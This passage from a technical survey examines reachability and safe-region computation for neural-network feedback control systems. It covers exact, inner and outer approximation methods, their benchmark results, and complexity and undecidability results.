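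*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) handles this by assuming the memory is empty at the start. It constructs a hybrid zonotope of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is an initial state and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting xₜ to a target and keeping the matching values of x₁ gives the exact backward reachable set, and restricting x₁ to an initial set gives the forward one. The regions apply only to states at the start of a run, because a state that is safe with an empty memory might be unsafe if the system reaches it mid-run.

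The formula includes a binary only for units that can switch. A fast bounding method identifies these units, since finding the tightest bounds would require two MILPs per unit. A user can also limit the number of binaries. For some units, the method then replaces the two line segments of the ReLU's graph with the triangle that encloses them, starting with the smallest triangles. This makes the set larger than the true one, and raising the limit shrinks it until it is exact.

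Zhang and Xu tested the method on a four-state system of two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with 4 memory units modelled the carts, and another with 8 memory units controlled them. The exact forward sets from a small initial set needed 3 binaries at step two and 9 at step five. The method does not have to unroll the network into a larger one, but the number of binaries still increases with the horizon.

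They then chose a small forbidden box and found the initial states that enter it at step five, along with the intermediate states. For a plain safety check, they recommend working forwards, because the initial set is usually much smaller than the whole domain and the formula is therefore simpler. Backward sets are useful mainly when the check fails, because they show which initial states cause the failure.

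### Where exactness ends

A hybrid zonotope is a union of polytopes, so it has only flat faces. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) point out in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, exact methods of this kind do not apply to general nonlinear plants. They enclose the plant's equations in a hybrid zonotope to get a set that is guaranteed to contain the true preimage but may be larger.

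The same formula is exact if the enclosure is exact, which is possible when the plant is PWA, as in the model of the pendulum beside the wall. If we kept the sine in the pendulum's gravity term, the preimage of a polytope would generally have curved edges, and no finite list of polytopes could match it exactly.

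## The case for inner and outer bounds on the regions

Exact regions are practical only for small closed loops. A list of polytopes soon becomes too long, and using a hybrid zonotope postpones the hard computation to later mixed-integer programs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) says exact preimages are infeasible to compute in general, and *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) says no scalable algorithm computes backward reachable sets directly when the controller is a neural network.

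A compromise is to bound each region with an inner approximation, which may miss some of its states, and an outer approximation, which may include states outside it. Most uses can tolerate errors in one direction, so they don't need the exact boundary.

### Which errors are harmless

Suppose controller B hands over to controller A when the state enters A's safe region. An inner approximation of that region sometimes keeps B in control longer than necessary, but A always succeeds after the handover. With an outer approximation, B could hand over at a state from which A fails.

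Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, list other purposes for which a yes-or-no answer is not informative enough, namely shielding (overriding a controller before it does harm), choosing between trained networks and improving their training. Each needs a different bound:

| Use | Bound | Effect of a loose bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over to a controller | Inner approximation of its safe region | The handover comes late |
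| Overriding a controller before it fails | Outer approximation of the states that may fail | Some overrides are unnecessary |
| Finding failing states for retraining | Inner approximation of the unsafe region | Some failing states wait for a later round |
| Showing that A's safe region is larger than B's | Inner approximation for A, outer for B | The comparison may be inconclusive |

An inner approximation of the safe region also gives an outer approximation of the set of states that may fail, since those states all lie in the rest of the permitted set. Trapped states count as failures here.

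As in a set check, a finite horizon weakens guarantees of avoiding failure more than guarantees of reaching the goal. States that provably reach the goal within T steps are safe permanently, but states outside an outer approximation of those that leave within T steps are guaranteed safe for only T steps. In the one-dimensional example, the state 0.62 lies outside the three-step unsafe region, but its trajectory leaves at the fifth step.

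### States that must reach a target and states that may

Under disturbances, the same starting state can lead to several outcomes, so Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) define two backward reachable sets in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The must-reach set contains the states that reach the target under every permitted disturbance, and the may-reach set contains those that reach it under at least one.

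Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.02 in either direction acts on the one-dimensional example. A state x in the middle piece moves to 0.5x plus the disturbance, so it is certain to reach the goal [−0.1, 0.1] in one step if |x| ≤ 0.16, and may reach it if |x| ≤ 0.24. Without the disturbance, the limit is 0.2.

If the target is a goal, we need an inner approximation of the must-reach set, because every state in it must reach the goal under every possible disturbance. If the target is an obstacle, we need an outer approximation of the may-reach set, because it must include every state that could lead to the obstacle. More computation can tighten both approximations, but it can't close the gap between the two sets. For example, from a state between 0.16 and 0.24, the disturbance determines whether the next state is in the goal.

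### Relaxing the network over a box

Propagating a target set backwards through a ReLU network is difficult. If a unit's output is zero, its input could be any number up to zero, so the set of possible inputs is unbounded. The weight matrices also often have no inverse. The exact methods avoid both problems by treating each affine cell separately, but they then have to process every cell.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, found a way to use fast forward tools instead. Those tools can bound a network's output by linear functions, but only over a known box of states. For a linear plant, the limits on the input are enough to find such a box:

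1. Ignore the network and find the states from which some permitted input leads to the target. Two linear programs per state variable give a box around them.
2. Over this box, compute one linear function that lies above the network's output and one that lies below it.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some input between these two functions leads to the target. The resulting box is an outer approximation of the true backward set.

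In the one-dimensional example, let the target be all states above 1. The input is at most 0.6, and 2x + 0.6 exceeds 1 only if x > 0.2, so the first step gives the box [0.2, 1]. Over this box, the controller's output lies between −0.6 and −0.375x − 0.225. The next state is therefore at most 1.625x − 0.225, which exceeds 1 only if x is above about 0.754. The true limit is 0.8, so the states between 0.754 and 0.8 are false alarms. Splitting the box at 0.6 before the second step removes them, because the bounds are then exact in the upper half, where no unit switches, and rule out the whole lower half.

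For an inner approximation, every input between the two linear functions has to lead to the target, instead of at least one.

To go back several steps, Rober et al. use each box as the next target. Errors then accumulate, because each box contains states that never reach the original target. A refined version also requires the trajectory to pass through all the later boxes and obey the controller's bounds at every step. They tested both versions on a double integrator, a plant whose state is position and velocity and whose input is acceleration. At the last step, the simple version gave a box with about 23 times the area of the smallest possible one. The refined version reduced this to 3.7 times but increased the running time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

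In their other example, working backwards has an advantage even for a set check. A robot approaches an obstacle, and the controller steers it above or below depending on its starting position. A single convex forward set has to contain both routes, so it also covers the obstacle between them, and the forward method cannot prove safety. Splitting the initial set helps only if the cut follows the controller's decision boundary exactly. The backward sets of the obstacle did not touch the initial set, which proved that the robot is safe for nine steps. This took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the inconclusive forward analysis.

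The method scales poorly to high dimensions. With n state variables, each box requires only 2n linear programs per step, but cutting each variable's range into r parts gives rⁿ boxes.

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) extended the method to nonlinear plants by enclosing the plant's equations between piecewise linear bounds and solving MILPs. They also point out that the user has to specify which earlier states are physically possible, because otherwise the backward set of an obstacle may include distant states with unrealistically high velocities.

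### The FaBRIC algorithms

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues improved the outer sets and added inner ones. Their algorithm for outer sets, DRiPy, starts from the whole domain and solves two MILPs per state variable to get a box. It then recomputes the bounds on the plant and the controller over this smaller box and repeats until the volume hardly changes. In the one-dimensional example, a second pass over [0.754, 1] gives the exact limit of 0.8, because no unit switches in that interval.

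For an inner set, they look for a large box inside the outer set whose forward reachable set provably lies in the target. They propose three ways to find it:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward check succeeds.
- CRISP samples states from the outer box, keeps those that land in the target and fits the largest possible box into their convex hull.
- CLEAN finds the largest box that contains none of the failing samples, which requires a MILP.

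With the disturbance of 0.02, SHARP could start from the may-reach interval [−0.24, 0.24] and shrink it to the must-reach interval [−0.16, 0.16]. CRISP and CLEAN produce only candidates, because a box can contain failing states between the samples. The algorithm accepts a candidate only if it passes the forward check.

The tests of these algorithms used three nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers and went back five steps. The table gives the volumes and times for the medium-sized controllers. HyBReach-MILP is the earlier method for nonlinear plants.

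| | TORA (cart on a spring) | Unicycle | Attitude control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hidden units | 300 | 500 | 192 |
| Outer set, HyBReach-MILP | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 373,000 in 1,903 s |
| Outer set, DRiPy | 0.041 in 5.2 s | 42 in 125 s | 125 in 1,060 s |
| Inner set, CRISP | 0.00038 in 8.8 s | 0.034 in 117 s | 0.00067 in 5,724 s |

For attitude control, DRiPy's outer set fills 0.02% of the domain, while the older outer set fills 63% and so rules out only 37%.

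The inner sets are much less impressive. The goals of the unicycle and attitude problems each have a volume of 1, so the inner set is about 3% as large as the goal for the unicycle and less than 0.1% for attitude control. The shape may explain part of the shortfall, since an axis-aligned box fits badly into a tilted region. An earlier program for inner sets, BURNS, found a larger set than CRISP on TORA but did not certify it, and it found no usable set on the other two plants. The outer sets in the table are for the obstacles and the inner sets are for the goals, so they do not bracket the same region.

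#### Meeting in the middle

The FaBRIC strategy uses these sets to check a given initial set. It runs a forward analysis from the initial set for the first F steps and a backward analysis from the target for the last B steps. If the forward set at step F lies inside the inner backward set of the goal, every trajectory reaches the goal. If no forward set intersects the obstacle, and the one at step F doesn't intersect the obstacle's outer backward sets either, every trajectory avoids the obstacle.

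A single forward run can prove both properties, but FaBRIC needs separate runs. The times below are in seconds, again for the medium-sized controllers.

| Plant | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

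FaBRIC therefore helps clearly on only one of the three plants. For the largest unicycle controller, it cut the total time from 2,928 seconds to 793. On attitude control, it helps if we only need to prove that the system avoids the obstacle. The backward part also covers only three of the unicycle's 50 steps, so the speed-up doesn't show that the method can bound a region over a long horizon.

The published domain for the unicycle allows speeds of at most 1, but the initial set has a speed of about 1.5. The outer sets cover only states inside the domain, so unless the published limit is a misprint, the proof also requires the car to have slowed to within that limit by step 47.

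### Preimages as unions of polytopes

A single box is a crude description of a region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage of a network's output set with many non-overlapping polytopes. It divides the inputs into boxes and computes linear bounds on the network's output over each one. Where even the pessimistic bound satisfies the condition on the output, the true output does too, so these inputs form a polytope of the inner approximation. The inputs where the optimistic bound satisfies the condition form a polytope of the outer approximation.

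For example, suppose we want the states in the box [0.2, 1] where the one-dimensional controller pushes left with a force of at least 0.5 (u ≤ −0.5). The exact set is [1/3, 1]. As before, the upper bound on u over the box [0.2, 1] is −0.375x − 0.225, which is at most −0.5 from about x = 0.733 upwards. This gives the inner approximation [0.733, 1], which covers 40% of the exact set. If we split the box at 0.6, the whole upper half qualifies, and a tighter bound in the lower half adds the states from 0.467 to 0.6, which raises the coverage to 80%.

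PREMAP always splits the box with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true preimage. It can halve the range of an input variable or separate the inputs where a chosen unit is active from those where it is inactive. Halving ranges works well with few inputs, but images require splitting on units. The program also adjusts the slopes of its bounds to improve the volume. The slope matters in the example, where the lower bound u ≥ −1.5x gives the exact outer approximation but u ≥ −0.6, which is also valid, rules out nothing.

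Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested PREMAP on controllers for two standard tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). Each network has two layers of 64 units. The program stopped when the inner approximation covered at least 75% of the preimage's volume, or when the outer one had at most 125% of that volume.

| Controller and range of states | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
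|---|---|---|
| CartPole, angular velocity from −2 to −1 | 25 polytopes, 77%, 13 s | 1 polytope, 121%, 2 s |
| CartPole, angular velocity from −2 to 0 | 66 polytopes, 76%, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 125%, 11 s |
| Lunar Lander, smallest range tested | 18 polytopes, 75%, 14 s | 1 polytope, 107%, 2 s |
| Lunar Lander, largest range tested | 97 polytopes, 75%, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 125%, 72 s |

The percentages are estimates from random samples, but the bounds are certain. Every state in an inner polytope leads to the stated output, and no state outside the outer polytopes does.

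These results cover a single decision of the network, not a trajectory. The CartPole preimage contains the states where the controller chooses one particular action, and we cannot tell from it whether the pole stays up. To compute a safe region, we would have to include the plant and repeat the computation backwards for every step. The labels would stay correct, because using an inner approximation at every step still gives an inner approximation of the exact region, but each step could lose more of the volume. If every step kept 75% of the volume, five steps would keep only 24%.

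On a small parking task, PREMAP took about 1.1 seconds for a network with two inputs and 20 units. An exact method took 3,175 seconds and could not handle the larger controllers. Exact computation can be faster than this comparison suggests. RPM, also an exact method, took 16 minutes for the oscillator's ten-step network, which has far more cells than the parking network.

Comparing PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a leading yes-or-no verifier, gives better evidence for computing bounds. On one CartPole problem, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to show that the required property fails somewhere in the given set. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes where the property holds, which together cover about 95% of the states that satisfy it.

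### Repeated set checks

A program that returns only yes or no can also bound the regions. We divide the permitted set into boxes and run two checks on each, one for whether all its states are safe and one for whether all are unsafe. If both fail, we split the box and repeat the checks. The boxes that pass the first check form an inner approximation of the safe region, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation.

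In the one-dimensional example, we start with [0, 1] and a horizon of five steps. Both checks fail, so we split the interval. All of [0, 0.5] is safe, but [0.5, 1] is mixed. The second split shows that [0.75, 1] is unsafe, the third shows that [0.625, 0.75] is also unsafe, and the fourth shows that [0.5, 0.5625] is safe. Only [0.5625, 0.625] is still undecided. Each further split halves the undecided interval, although the checks need longer horizons as the boxes approach 0.6.

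With exact checks and a long enough horizon, a box that contains no trapped states stays undecided only if it is mixed. With approximate checks, it may also stay undecided because the bounds are too loose. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a method that tells these cases apart using simulations that take little compute. If some simulations from a box succeed and others fail, the box is mixed, and no verifier can prove all of it safe or all of it unsafe. If they all agree, the bounds may be too loose, and the method splits the box along the dimension that loosens them most.

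#### How many boxes it takes

The boundary between the safe and unsafe regions has one dimension fewer than the space itself. It is a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three. Suppose that the permitted set is a cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions, and that the boundary has area A. (In two dimensions, A is a length.) With boxes of side h, the boundary passes through about A/hⁿ⁻¹ of them. These are the undecided boxes, and each has volume hⁿ, so their total volume is about Ah. If we want to leave only a fraction ε of the cube undecided, we need h = ε/A, and the number of undecided boxes is about

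Aⁿ / εⁿ⁻¹.

The larger boxes away from the boundary increase the total only by a factor that depends on n. For A = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| State variables | Undecided boxes | Time for two checks per box at 0.1 s each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 1 million | about 2 days |
| 6 | 10 billion | about 63 years |

Halving the undecided fraction doubles the number of boxes in two dimensions but multiplies it by 32 in six. Running the checks in parallel helps in four dimensions but not much in six.

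*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes the same procedure for a network on its own and concludes that it soon becomes infeasible, because every box requires solving a hard verification problem. One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), the computed boxes cover a chosen share of the preimage, but only with a chosen probability.

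Loose bounds can leave far more of the state space undecided than the formula suggests. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, describes how Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided a two-dimensional state space into 10,000 boxes, ran 5,000 simulations from each box to find failures, and then tried to prove the remaining boxes safe. After both steps, 3,868 boxes, or 38.7% of the space, were still undecided. The verifier could handle at most three steps of the closed loop at once, so loose bounds may account for more of the undecided boxes than the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions does.

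Akinwande and colleagues classify some of these boxes without analysing the network. The controller's output always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far the plant can travel even in the worst case. Any box further than this limit from the forbidden states is safe.

#### Sorting boxes when the controller is not fixed

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, sort boxes in this way for a different problem. They aim to find the largest set of states in which some permitted input can always keep the system. Their network models the plant, or the part of it that simple equations miss, so the result does not establish whether a particular fixed controller is safe. But the states outside this set form the losing set, where every controller must fail. In the one-dimensional example, the maximal controlled invariant set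 is [−0.6, 0.6].

Their algorithm starts with the whole permitted set as the candidate. It keeps a box if a single input provably sends all of it into the current candidate, and otherwise splits it until the pieces reach a minimum size. It discards the minimum-size boxes that still fail and repeats until nothing changes. A second algorithm collects boxes from which every input leads out of the permitted set or into a box already known to be outside, and the remaining boxes are undetermined.

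Ye and colleagues show that testing finitely many inputs is enough, although infinitely many are possible. For a given box, the bounds on the next state are linear functions of the input. As the input varies, the guarantee that the next state lies in the candidate can be gained or lost only when one of these bounds crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the inputs into finitely many regions, and the algorithm tests one input from each.

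Both of their examples have two state variables. In a lane-keeping task with steering angles of up to 5 degrees, computing the inner approximation took 0.35 seconds with 32 divisions per side and 3.81 seconds with 1,024. In the other example, a point moves through a turbulent flow modelled by a network with 768 units, and the running time rose much faster:

| Divisions per side | Time |
|---|---|
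| 1,024 | 79.5 s |
| 2,048 | 245.1 s |
| 4,096 | 2,056.3 s |

Doubling the resolution should roughly double the number of boxes along a curve, but the last doubling multiplied the time by more than eight. The time per box probably rises too, since a finer grid has more edges to cross and so more input regions to test. The undetermined area shrank with each refinement in both examples.

#### Boxes and tilted polytopes

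Boxes are inefficient because they can only approximate a sloping boundary by a staircase. If the boundary is the diagonal of a square, repeated halving leaves 128 undecided boxes when their share of the area first falls below 1%, while two triangles describe both regions exactly.

The boundaries of a PWA closed loop are made of flat pieces like this diagonal. For a fixed horizon, each piece comes from one sequence of affine cells, so a polytope that follows the cells can cover a whole piece. The number of polytopes then depends on the number of pieces, not on ε.

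Methods like PREMAP get part of this benefit without listing the cells. If no unit switches inside a box, the linear bounds are exact, and a tilted polytope can follow the boundary without error. The only boxes left to split are those where the boundary meets a surface on which some unit switches. These places have two dimensions fewer than the space, so there are about B/hⁿ⁻² such boxes, where B measures the total extent of these places. Their volume is about Bh², and leaving a fraction ε undecided takes about

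Bⁿᐟ² / ε⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾ᐟ²

boxes. For B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 boxes in four dimensions instead of a million, and 10,000 in six dimensions instead of ten billion.

But B grows with the number of cells and can be far greater than 1 for a large network. With 200 units and six state variables, the estimate Nⁿ/n! gives about 90 billion cells. Not all of them touch the boundary, but following the boundary through those that do could take as many polytopes as the staircase has boxes. Aligned polytopes therefore reduce the number of pieces most for small networks and decision trees, which have few cells.

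## How much harder the region is than the yes-or-no answer

Describing a region may take an enormous number of polytopes or boxes, but checking a given set can also be slow, because a mixed-integer solver may have to try exponentially many combinations. To compare the two problems rather than particular programs for solving them, we have to compare the work each problem requires in the worst case.

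A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. It is NP-complete or coNP-complete if it is among the hardest problems in that class, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

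### With a fixed horizon

For continuous PWA maps with at least two state variables, *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* gives this picture:

| Question | Within T steps | With no limit on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given state reach the target? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Does some state in the initial set reach the target? | NP-complete | Undecidable |
| Do all states in the initial set reach the target? | coNP-complete | Undecidable |

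For one state and a fixed horizon, simulation is enough, since it evaluates the map at most T times.

If some state in a set reaches the target, the sequence of cells its trajectory visits is a short proof that it does. Given this sequence, a linear program can find a starting state that follows it. The numbers in the program come from multiplying up to T matrices, but the paper proves that their length grows only in proportion to T, so they don't become too long to handle.

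A set check determines whether every state in the initial set reaches the target within T steps. A "no" can be proved briefly with a sequence of cells along which some trajectory misses the target for all T steps. In general, there is no short proof of a "yes" unless NP = coNP. The certificates that Gokavarapu proposes are consistent with this, because they need an entry for every branch that the solver discards.

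The hardness proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers A₁, …, Aₙ add up to a given total B. For 3, 5 and 8 with a total of 11, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 11. The proof turns any such problem into a map with two state variables. The first variable stores the running total and the position in the list, and the digits of the second store which numbers to include. At each step the map reads the leading digit, adds the next number to the running total if the digit marks it for inclusion, and deletes the digit.

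The initial set contains a starting state for each of the 2ⁿ selections, and the target is a small box that corresponds to the total B. Most states in the initial set do not encode a selection, but a continuous map must be defined on them too. The construction ensures that these states reach the target only if a state that encodes a selection also does.

This map has only about seven pieces for each number in the list, and the algorithm receives all of them as part of the input. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of possible sequences of cells, not from finding the cells of a large network.

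Checking a single step can be much easier. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved that checking a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time in the number of units if the number of inputs is fixed. The units divide the input space into pieces, and the algorithm solves linear programs on these pieces. It can also check whether a linear plant under such a controller stays in a given polytope for one step. For N units and n inputs, the bound grows like Nⁿ⁺² times the time needed to solve one linear program, so it includes a factor of N⁴ for two inputs and N¹⁴ for twelve.

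### The size of the answer

The region differs from the yes-or-no answer in a more basic way, because writing it down can take exponentially long. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show this:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5).

On [0, 1], f(x) is 2x up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that. Mathematicians call f the tent map because its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Let f be the closed loop, with [0.6, 0.7] as the goal and [0, 1] as the permitted set, which no trajectory leaves.

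The states that land in the goal at step one form two intervals, [0.3, 0.35] and [0.65, 0.7]. Each interval has two preimages, one on each side of the tent and each half as wide. Step two therefore gives [0.15, 0.175], [0.325, 0.35], [0.65, 0.675] and [0.825, 0.85]. Going back T steps gives 2ᵀ intervals, each 0.1/2ᵀ wide.

These intervals never merge, because T applications of f stretch each of 2ᵀ equal sections of [0, 1] over all of [0, 1]. Each section therefore contains one of the intervals, away from its ends. For T = 10, there are 1,024 intervals, each about 0.0001 wide.

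The safe region is slightly simpler, because it also counts earlier arrivals. For instance, [0.65, 0.7] is already part of the goal, so it adds nothing. We can count the remaining intervals by cutting [0, 1] at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and noting which sections f maps onto which:

| Horizon T | Intervals that land in the goal at exactly step T | Separate intervals in the T-step safe region | Interval images for a set check (at most) |
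|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 700 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 374,176 | 230 |

The number of safe intervals grows by a factor of about 1.87 per step in the long run.

Checking a given interval avoids all this because a continuous map sends an interval to an interval. To check whether every state in the interval lands in the goal at exactly step T, we compute T interval images and compare the last one with the goal. Each image requires only the values of f at the two ends of the previous interval, and at 0.5 if the interval contains it.

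The reach-avoid check takes a little longer, because states may arrive at different times and we have to remove them as they do. Each removal can split one interval in two, so the number of intervals rises by at most one per step. This gives at most T(T + 3)/2 images, the figure in the last column. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses interval images in the same way to prove that bounded-time reachability takes polynomial time when the repeated network has only one unit per layer.

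Printing an interval takes at least one step, so no algorithm can print 374,176 intervals in 230 steps. The gap between 65 images and 700 intervals therefore does not depend on any unproved conjecture about NP.

The gap depends on how the region is represented. A hybrid zonotope can describe all 1,024 intervals for T = 10 with ten binary variables, one per step for the unit that switches at 0.5 (the other unit is always active). The gap also depends on the map. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the closed loop is increasing, so the preimage of an interval is always a single interval, and the safe region is one interval for every horizon. The tent map folds the state space at every step, which multiplies the number of intervals.

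### Counting the unsafe inputs

Suppose we give up the list and only want to know how large the unsafe region is. Marzari and colleagues studied this problem for a single decision of a network, under the name #DNN-Verification. They place a grid over the allowed inputs and count the grid points that violate a property. In their example, a small network with two inputs should never give a negative output. On a grid with spacing 0.01, the output is negative at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

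Counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP problem. The proof adapts an older construction that turns a logical formula into a network. Each violating input of the network matches exactly one solution of the formula, so counting the inputs also counts the solutions. Counting is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, since a count above zero means that a violation exists.

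The result also holds for closed loops, even for one step. If the plant stores its input, so that x′ = u, the closed loop is the network itself. Given a list of non-overlapping boxes, we could easily count the grid points by adding up those in each box, so computing such a list must be at least as hard as counting.

Since exact counting by repeated splitting soon becomes infeasible, Marzari and colleagues propose an estimation method, CountingProVe. It samples some violating inputs, splits the range of one input variable at the samples' median and keeps one half at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then doubles that count once per split, which would give the true total if every split divided the violations evenly. Because the splits are even only on average, it divides the result by a safety factor and takes the lowest of several runs.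 This gives a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with a provable probability.

#### Networks with one input

Bournez and colleagues showed that networks can be hard to analyze even with a single input between 0 and 1. Many hardness proofs use a separate input for each variable of a logical formula, but theirs encodes all the variables as base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". With two variables, the four possible assignments become the numbers 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

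The network has to reject all other inputs, and it does this mainly by repeating a simple map. If the first digit is 1 or 3, the map deletes it and shifts the others forward. Otherwise it outputs 1, and applying it again leaves the 1 unchanged. After n repetitions, the result is 0 only for the 2ⁿ numbers that encode an assignment. The map jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, but a ReLU network cannot jump, so it uses a very steep slope at each point instead. Further layers correct for inputs that these slopes wrongly let through, then check the formula clause by clause. The network's output can be zero only if the formula has a solution.

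Deciding whether such a network can output zero is NP-complete with four units per layer and takes polynomial time with one. Two and three units are still open. If inputs are restricted to the 2ⁿ encoded ones, three units are enough for NP-completeness, and counting the zeros is #P-complete. Bournez and colleagues could not extend the counting result to all inputs in [0, 1], because their repair step can map several inputs to the same assignment.

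This is consistent with the fast check for the tent map, where only one number passes from each step to the next, so an interval describes all the possible values. A network with four units per layer can pass four numbers from each layer to the next. The states that arise from an interval of inputs then form a bent line in four dimensions, which can have exponentially many segments.

### Without a horizon

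With exact arithmetic, a simulation runs forever only if it starts from a trapped state. Since the problem is undecidable even for single states, no algorithm can recognise every trapped state. If one could, running it alongside the simulation would decide the problem for every state. Simulation can therefore confirm that a state is safe but cannot always confirm that it is not.

A similar result holds for sets when the closed loop is continuous. Suppose that every trajectory from a closed, bounded initial set enters the interior of the goal and stays in the interior of the permitted set until then. Each initial state then has a neighbourhood whose states all do the same in the same number of steps. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the initial set, so a single horizon T works for the whole set. Repeating an exact set check with increasing horizons will find this T. If some state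 in the set is trapped, the search may continue forever without an answer.

#### Why the arithmetic has to be exact

The tent map shows how rounding can change the result. In exact arithmetic, a state that starts at 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, and each step of the tent map shifts one of them out. So from any start between 0.5 and 1, the computed state reaches 0 within 54 steps and stays there.

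One could instead treat the rounded system as the real one. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* does this by rounding every state down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ. This leaves finitely many states, so every trajectory eventually repeats and the reachability problems become decidable. They are PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory but may need exponential time. With two state variables and n = 53, there are about 8 × 10³¹ states, so waiting for a state to repeat may take too long in practice.

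#### Stability

The undecidability results also cover closed loops very similar to those in control engineering. A saturated linear system follows x′ = sat(Ax), where A is a matrix and sat limits each coordinate to [−1, 1]. Löfberg (2026) recounts in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is globally asymptotically stable. A system is globally asymptotically stable if all its trajectories converge to the origin and those that start close to the origin stay close.

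Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, noted that the result extends to linear plants with ReLU controllers. Two ReLUs per coordinate are enough to build the saturation:

sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1.

With the plant x′ = u and the controller u = sat(Ax), the closed loop is the saturated system. For n state variables, the controller needs a single hidden layer of 2n units.

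The same construction shows that a set check without a horizon is undecidable. Near the origin, the system follows x′ = Ax, and we can tell from the eigenvalues of A whether it converges there. If it does, we can choose as the goal a small polytope around the origin from which every trajectory converges. Since every trajectory enters the box [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step, the whole system is stable if and only if every state in this box reaches the goal. An algorithm for either the set check or the exact safe region would therefore decide stability. Without a horizon, no algorithm can solve either problem in general, so computing the region is no longer harder than the set check in this respect.

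Löfberg extended the result in September 2026 to the optimisation-based controllers of model predictive control. They are also PWA, but they form a special class, so the earlier proofs did not automatically apply to them. One of Löfberg's constructions has the plant x′ = 2Ax + u and a controller that looks only one step ahead. It minimises |u|² + |x′|² subject to x′ being in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. Replacing u by x′ − 2Ax turns this objective into

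2|x′ − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

The best x′ is therefore the point of the box closest to Ax, which is sat(Ax), so the closed loop is again a saturated system. The problem remains undecidable even if the initial states are limited to the box. A separate construction needs only three state variables and six inputs. These controllers involve no learning, so undecidability is not specific to neural networks.

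### One state variable and two pieces

All of the undecidable cases so far need at least two state variables. A closed loop with one state variable and two affine cells starts with a number x and repeats one rule: if x < c, replace x by a₁x + b₁, and otherwise by a₂x + b₂. *Reachability problems for PAMs* (Kurganskyy and Potapov, 2015) described it as an open problem whether an algorithm can always decide if x ever reaches a given number. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) still listed the problem as open in general.

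Ghahremani and colleagues solved the case in which the map is injective, meaning that no two states have the same successor. Their algorithm also works if the target is an interval, such as a goal region. The map can be discontinuous where its two pieces meet, so the result also covers some closed loops with decision-tree controllers.

Kurganskyy and Potapov analyse the fractions that a trajectory visits. This is simple for the tent map, because doubling a fraction never increases its denominator. A trajectory from 2/5 can visit only the six multiples of 1/5 from 0 to 1, so it must soon repeat. We can therefore decide by simulation whether any given fraction is safe or trapped under the tent map.

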